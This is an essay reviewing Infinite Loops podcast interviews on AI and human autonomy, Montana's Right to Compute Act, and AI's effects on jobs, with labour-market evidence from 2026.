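Infinite Loops' *Brendan McCord — AI and the Philosophy of Technology* (2024) covers existential risk, the schools of thought on AI and "The Religious Nature of the E/Acc Movement". McCord, a former submarine officer who sold two companies before turning to philosophy, founded the Cosmos Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI and philosophy.

McCord later discussed the same schools with Johnathan Bi, the philosophy lecturer whom O'Shaughnessy had interviewed in 2022 and who now runs Cosmos with McCord. In *Transcript for Interview with Brendan McCord on Autonomy and AI*, Bi (2025) summarized McCord as believing that accelerationists, effective altruists and people focused on existential risk all miss something essential. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many concluded that preventing an AI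 catastrophe was a good candidate. Accelerationists start from AI's benefits. Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which was on the episode's reading list, argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that AI could have prevented.

The missing element is human autonomy. Bi gave the example of a clever friend who asks ChatGPT where to eat, what to write to women on dating apps and what to do each day. He asks because the advice is good, and it gets better as ChatGPT learns more about him. In Bi's summary, McCord thinks handing over decisions like this is "the real danger of AI that no one is talking about".

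In *From Philosophy to Code* (2025), an Oxford interview with Caroline Green, McCord described how he tries to prepare his own children, then four and six. He suggests asking a child who is right when Mommy and Daddy disagree, then when Daddy and ChatGPT disagree, and then when ChatGPT and Claude disagree. He said children who have used AI will probably choose ChatGPT over their father but be unsure about ChatGPT and Claude. He wants them to notice when they are deciding whether to believe something. He thinks adults have to learn this too, and also have to learn to tell their own thoughts from "the pull of algorithmic suggestion". When he asked his daughter whether AI could be a friend, she said it could talk with you like one, "but it doesn't really love you".

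McCord told Green that AI already mediates 20% of people's waking lives. That would be more than three hours a day, which is believable only if the figure includes the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. He responds by supporting what he calls philosopher-builders, technologists who ask what their products are for. Cosmos had backed 100 projects in a year with grants of $2,000 to $10,000. It also supports an Oxford lab where a former leader of an OpenAI research team studies how machines could help people develop virtue, research McCord thinks is hard to justify within a company's business model.

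McCord and O'Shaughnessy had also discussed Adam Smith's "man of system". In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith describes a reformer so attached to an ideal plan that he tries to arrange people like pieces on a chessboard, forgetting that each piece has "a principle of motion of its own". In AI, Smith's warning applies equally to regulators who think they can choose one safe path for everybody, companies that expect a single superintelligence to organize the world, and chatbot designers who let their product run people's lives. Other topics in the episode, such as adaptive systems and the resilience that comes from variety, fit the same line of thought.

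A society of people trying different things can certainly correct more mistakes than a planner can, but only if it survives them. People who take catastrophic risk seriously fear that humanity might not survive its first mistake with superintelligence. They can also share McCord's concern for autonomy, but a person who lets ChatGPT choose every restaurant can stop tomorrow, while a humanity that has lost control to AI can't regain it. Relying on AI for everyday choices may even make that loss of control more likely, since people who are used to deferring to AI are less likely to notice when they shouldn't.

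### Julie Fredrickson and the right to compute

Julie Fredrickson, a venture investor, returned to the show in October 2026 to discuss Montana's Right to Compute Act, which she had campaigned for. Infinite Loops calls it the first state law of its kind. The 2025 law ties the use of computing resources to constitutional rights such as property. A government that restricts that use must have a compelling interest and tailor the restriction narrowly to it. This is similar to strict scrutiny, a hard test to pass that American courts apply to laws limiting fundamental rights.

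Disputes over data centers have been among the law's first tests. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) describes a plan for a 5,000-acre data center in Broadview. Residents worried about water and energy prices, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of county voters approve any such project. County officials weren't sure they could legally regulate the data center. The commission chair, Mark Morse, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

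In Missoula, CubCloud AI sued the city on November 4 over a zoning change that blocks data centers. Its lawyers argue that a blanket ban can't be narrowly tailored to problems such as noise and pollution, according to *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026). The surrounding county has been more cautious. *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations* (Fairbanks, 2026) reported nine days later that the county's commissioners had accepted a study of data centers' effects and told staff to draft new zoning rules. Rules aimed at specific harms should have a better chance under the Act than a ban. Although the right it protects sounds like one for individuals, it has so far been most useful to companies that want to build data centers.

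Fredrickson and O'Shaughnessy also discussed nuclear power and the "encryption wars" as precedents for regulating AI. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. Programmers published the code anyway, and the government had largely given up by 2000. Online banking and shopping now depend on encryption. Critics of nuclear regulation argue that strict safety rules made reactors so expensive that utilities burned more coal, whose pollution killed far more people than reactor accidents did. Fredrickson has invested in Valar Atomics, which develops small reactors, so she has a financial interest in that argument.

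Both cases show that excessive caution can do harm, but not that AI is similar. Encryption mainly protects information and doesn't pursue goals or break into other people's systems. Nuclear power developed alongside strict controls on bomb-grade material and international inspections, which few supporters of nuclear energy would want to abolish. People who fear an AI catastrophe could reasonably take the inspections as their model.

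AI inspectors would probably start with computing power. Code is easy to copy and hide, but training the most powerful models takes enormous data centers of specialized chips, which are much easier to find. A right to compute therefore protects what a government would most need to control. Montana's law can't stop Congress from acting, and preventing a catastrophe would surely count as a compelling interest. But before any disaster had happened, it would be hard to show that a particular limit was necessary.

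## What did guests expect AI to do to jobs?

Infinite Loops covered the end of the stable job as early as September 2023. The notes to O'Shaughnessy's *Dror Poleg — The Future of Work* (2023) list "Uncertainty & the death of the 'job'", along with universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work.

Poleg, who writes about work and cities, later gave a reason to expect human jobs to survive. According to Keen On's *AI Is Too Busy to Take Your Job*, he thinks AI uses so much energy that society will save computing power for critical tasks and leave much of the rest to people. This is an argument from comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either $500 worth of drug research or $50 worth of bookkeeping. While computing is scarce, it makes sense to use it for drug research and hire a bookkeeper, even if the computer keeps better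 books. But the bookkeeper is safe only while computing costs more than the bookkeeper. As computing gets cheaper, the job may survive for a while at falling pay.

Other guests said more about who would do well out of the change. Dan Shipper had the most encouraging answer.

### The allocation economy

Shipper runs Every, a media company that publishes essays and podcasts about AI. He recorded his Infinite Loops episode, *How I Learned To Stop Worrying and Love The Allocation Economy*, in the second half of 2024, around the time OpenAI was introducing a new voice mode for ChatGPT. At the start, O'Shaughnessy said he and Shipper were both very excited about where things were heading but also felt "a little bit of trepidation".

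Shipper noticed that people new to AI have the same trouble as new managers. Some hand over a task and get poor work back, while others spell out every step and might as well have done the job themselves. He thinks AI users, like managers, have to learn when to delegate and when to supervise closely. He also expects vision and taste to become more valuable, along with the ability to break a task into small parts and know who or what should do each one. He calls the result an allocation economy, in which "you're compensated based on your ability to allocate intelligence", meaning that people are paid for directing AI's work more than for doing the work themselves.

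He said less about which skills will lose value. Presumably knowing things will count for less, since he contrasts the allocation economy with today's knowledge economy. O'Shaughnessy suggested one such skill in later interviews, telling two other guests that a good memory had been a great advantage in his career but matters less now that everyone has quick, cheap answers in their pocket.

Shipper pointed out that few Americans are managers, because staff are expensive. AI is cheap, so many more people will be able to learn to manage. That weakens his forecast about pay, since managers earn well partly because there are so few of them. If anyone with a subscription can direct a team of AIs, doing so becomes an ordinary skill and should earn ordinary pay. AI systems have also started to do some of the allocating, and by late 2026 they often worked in teams and split up tasks among themselves.

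O'Shaughnessy tested Shipper's thesis by asking ChatGPT whether the argument was weak. ChatGPT replied that it was too broad and that poor data or a shortage of computing power might be the real bottleneck. When he asked for an improved version, it gave examples such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that struggled to give good advice on treating cancer, and attributed the failure to how the system had combined different kinds of knowledge. That explanation fits Shipper's thesis, but O'Shaughnessy had asked ChatGPT to strengthen the argument, and the failure could just as well show that the AI wasn't good enough.

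O'Shaughnessy asked Shipper why other people are so reluctant to use such a good tool, and never made him answer the original objections. After an hour and a half he admitted that "we didn't get into any of the downsides, of which there are many". Shipper also has a commercial interest in the subject, since Every sells courses on AI and advises large companies on where to use it.

### Containers and taxi drivers

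Sangeet Paul Choudary, who wrote *Reshuffle*, told O'Shaughnessy in *AI and our System Reshuffle* (September 2025) that AI will first change how industries work and what companies compete on. Companies will then reorganize, he said, which will change people's jobs. He thinks that asking which tasks AI will automate is the wrong way to start.

His main example is the shipping container. Before containers, dockworkers loaded and unloaded goods by hand, ships waited a long time in port, and delivery dates were unreliable. Containers let cranes do the lifting. Someone who looked just at tasks would have predicted only that dockworkers would lose their jobs.

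The bigger change came when trucking, rail and shipping companies agreed on a standard container size, so that a container could travel from factory to customer under one contract. Shipping became reliable. Manufacturers no longer had to make everything in one place and could buy parts from other countries, so the makers of those parts had to compete worldwide. Businesses also needed less stock in reserve, so middlemen who had held that stock lost work, even though cranes had not taken over their tasks.

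Choudary expects AI to have similar effects because it also helps people coordinate, without requiring them to agree on a standard first. On a building project, for instance, architects, engineers and contractors all use different software. An AI can read the architect's model, the contractor's marked-up PDF and the schedule, and combine them into one picture of the project. Start-ups already do this with files from established programs such as AutoCAD. On this reasoning, AI may threaten the jobs of people who chase up drawings and reconcile schedules before it threatens those of architects.

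O'Shaughnessy found the thesis compelling, but he raised more objections here than in the other interviews. He asked what would happen when regulators intervened, particularly in the European Union. He also expected established companies to sue, as Getty Images had sued Stability AI, whose board he used to chair. Choudary replied that incumbents often can't copy a new design without hurting their existing business. He expected the lawsuits to drag on until the two sides agreed how to share the money.

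The container is a good example of why job forecasts go wrong, but Choudary is describing it in hindsight. He doesn't know which middlemen AI will make unnecessary, and if the largest effects are the hardest to foresee, his own forecasts could miss them too.

About eight years before the interview, he began to distinguish between people who work "above the algorithm" and people who work "below" it. Uber's data scientists work above it because they design the system that tells the drivers, who work below it, what to do. Google Maps had already taken over navigation, so a newcomer could find an address as well as a driver with 18 years' experience. The remaining work, driving from one point to another, was so standard that Uber could swap one driver for another and set the price itself.

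The drivers fell below the algorithm even though nobody had automated their jobs. Navigation software helped them and their competitors equally. Choudary expects AI to do the same to office workers. He mentioned studies in which less skilled workers gained more from AI than experts did. This narrows the gap between the two groups, which people often welcome, but it also gives employers less reason to pay extra for an expert.

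O'Shaughnessy had heard the same complaint from a London taxi driver. The city's black cab drivers spend years memorizing its streets, a body of learning called "the Knowledge". When O'Shaughnessy explained why he was in London, the driver told him, "I hate what you're doing because you're wiping out all of my advantage".

The Uber driver was right about his own position, although passengers and new drivers gained from the change. Whether AI does the same to other workers depends on what work it leaves them. A doctor who uses AI to read scans still has to examine patients and discuss treatment with them. A translator who only approves an AI's sentences is in a position much closer to the driver's.

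A job that is hard to automate can also end up below the algorithm. Choudary pointed out that many platforms for elderly care pay only for tasks they can measure and send whoever is available, although people often say that nothing can replace the human touch and he agrees that it is valuable. He would pay caregivers more the longer they stay with the same person. O'Shaughnessy proposed AI companions after seeing people crying alone in their rooms at a rehabilitation facility. He said that others had called him a monster for suggesting it.

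### Where will people learn judgment?

Choudary advises office workers to look for skills that become more valuable as answers become easier to get. The first is curiosity, or asking the right question, because an answer to the wrong question sends people further in the wrong direction. He also recommends curation, or knowing which answers to keep, and judgment, which people develop by acting on their choices and living with the results.

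Choudary tried to design a job interview that would reveal these qualities. Candidates would have every AI tool available and very open questions, and the interviewer would watch what they asked the AI and which answers they trusted. At a few points they would have to commit fully to one choice. When O'Shaughnessy asked how people would game it, Choudary said a more basic problem was that most interviewers haven't learned to recognize these qualities either, so the process could easily become arbitrary or favor friends. O'Shaughnessy's own company avoids relying on interviews by giving promising candidates three-to-six-month contracts.

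Other guests gave similar advice. In *The Experimentation Machine*, O'Shaughnessy asked the venture capitalist Jeff Bussgang what a 21-year-old should focus on. Bussgang chose judgment, taste, discernment and strategic thinking, which he considers uniquely human. He called this "the Revenge of the Liberal Arts" and recommended Shakespeare, Homer and the best films.

Bussgang also saw a difficulty with his advice. People used to develop judgment by doing the basic work of their field, such as evaluating a stock or writing software. He asked how young people will know what excellent work looks like if AI does that basic work for them. Reading Homer may teach them a lot about human motives, but they would still have to learn elsewhere how to spot a mistake in a company's accounts.

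O'Shaughnessy raised the same problem with Choudary, saying that plentiful junior roles were disappearing, and with them the chance to learn from a mentor. Investment banks used to pay trainees well to revise presentations at all hours, and an AI will do it without complaining. Choudary replied that careers would no longer lead from a single degree to a single kind of job. People would learn and earn in the same places, and could "rent skilled labor at $20 a month" from AI to start something of their own. O'Shaughnessy agreed, but this leaves open where a new graduate would find the first of those places.

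The prediction that the future will reward taste and judgment also suits the successful investors and authors who make it, because they believe they have both. O'Shaughnessy frankly told Choudary he was delighted because "nature has made me kind of good in those three things". But he was also scared that a cognitive elite would pull away from everyone else and destabilize society, and he returned to this fear more than once.

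### Inside an "AI first" company

O'Shaughnessy Ventures puts some of these ideas into practice. In *The Last Human Chief Of Staff* (February 2026), O'Shaughnessy spoke with his own chief of staff, Jean-Marc Daecius, and explained that an "AI first" company gives AI all the work it can do, so that people don't spend their time on tedious tasks.

Daecius finds that email destroys his concentration. He wants an AI to read it and show him only what he needs to know, alongside his meetings and most important tasks. On days full of meetings, the AI would move small tasks to the top of his list, and on quiet days it would set aside hours for a large project.

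Daecius had already replaced some office routines with AI. When he suggested a new tool, O'Shaughnessy asked him to write a proposal. Daecius started to draw what the tool would look like, found it quicker to code it with AI, and brought in a working version on Monday instead of a proposal. The company now uses it almost every day. Another time, he was too tired to work out how to get some information from a customer database, so he gave the company's AI system access and it fetched the information. The publishing side uses AI to look for people whose writing suggests they would like a particular book, then emails them about it.

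These examples support O'Shaughnessy's claim that a small company can now do work that used to need a much larger staff. Bussgang gave a more extreme example, BoldVoice, an English accent coaching app that had seven employees and more than $10 million in annual recurring revenue. His firm has invested in it, and he chose it because it was exceptional.

It is less clear that Daecius will be the last human in his post. The work he wants to hand over is mostly clerical. He also builds software, writes essays for the company's newsletter and decides which ideas are worth pursuing, and AI has given him more time for all of these. Bussgang had also just hired a chief of staff to build AI agents for his firm, so the attempt to automate the role was, at that point, creating work for people who hold it.

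In February, Daecius himself doubted that AI agents should be called agents. He compared them to an absurdly complicated machine made of jello and thought AI lacked curiosity. Agents improved a lot over the rest of the year, and by December they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress makes his forecast about his own job more plausible than it seemed given his doubts.

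Daecius was also talking to his employer. O'Shaughnessy said that the phrase "last human chief of staff" had won Daecius the job, although four months earlier O'Shaughnessy had told Bussgang that he had come up with it himself. Whoever coined it, Daecius was unlikely to say on the show that running the company this way was a mistake. When the two men discussed programmers at large companies who avoid AI, O'Shaughnessy recalled Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to convince a man of something when his salary depends on not understanding it. The same bias can affect people who are paid to believe in AI.

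### People who lose out

O'Shaughnessy brought up job losses with Daecius. He said he wasn't worried about talented people, but about a 55-year-old who has done the same work for 30 years and loses it through no fault of their own. He didn't want to see pitchforks in Union Square or a Luddite as *Time* magazine's person of the year.

Daecius, drawing on an essay he had just written, answered that humanoid robots would tend forests of mixed food plants. As they took over growing, harvesting and delivery, he said, the price of food would fall toward that of oxygen. O'Shaughnessy then made the optimistic case himself, saying that the robots would be "incredibly deflationary", that food would get better, and that scarcity would matter less for many things. Neither said what the 55-year-old should do in the meantime. Even free food wouldn't replace a salary, since Americans spend only about a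 tenth of their disposable income on food.

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s because they blamed the machines for falling wages. In *Explaining the World Through Geography*, a few weeks before the Daecius episode, O'Shaughnessy and the writer Tomás Pueyo discussed why the Luddites might have been right. There is a good case that they were right about their own lives. Industrial machinery eventually made Britain much richer, but handloom weavers' earnings collapsed over the following decades, and many weavers didn't live to see the benefits.

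Choudary took this problem more seriously than Daecius did. He told O'Shaughnessy that he knew content writers who had lost their jobs and couldn't find anything that paid as well. He called retraining a "cop-out answer", arguing that machines learn faster than people and nobody knows which skills the new economy will reward. He also thought a basic income wouldn't be enough, because it would give people money but not a way back into work. O'Shaughnessy said the evidence against basic income was "fairly overwhelming", but he would still consider it because he expected such large changes. His description of the evidence is too strong, since trials have had mixed results.

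Choudary preferred to slow automation down in places. For example, if AI could do a task with 70% accuracy, the government might not let companies automate it until accuracy reached 90%. Workers would keep doing the task while they moved into other work. This would reduce efficiency somewhat, but a bigger problem is that AI can improve very quickly, as it did on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so the threshold might not give a 55-year-old much time to make that move.

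### The evidence by late 2026

AI has so far affected young workers more clearly than 55-year-olds. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The 19% is a gap between groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs.

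A report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and suggested AI as a possible cause.

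AI is probably not the whole explanation. The 1.5 million figure rests on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. Many companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose. The decline began only about five months after ChatGPT's release, which is very early for AI to have replaced many people.

Evidence from other countries is also mixed. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026), the Banque de France reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs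 with little exposure to AI.

O'Shaughnessy's remark about junior roles has therefore held up better than his view of who would suffer. If companies adjust by not hiring, a 55-year-old with a job may keep it until retirement, while a graduate never gets one. Choudary's thresholds would do little for that graduate, because they mainly protect people who already have work. The figures don't measure how well people direct AI, so they don't directly test Shipper's forecast. But young people have the same cheap access to AI as everyone else, and so far that hasn't closed the gap.

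Choudary's point about pay also has some support. Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money.
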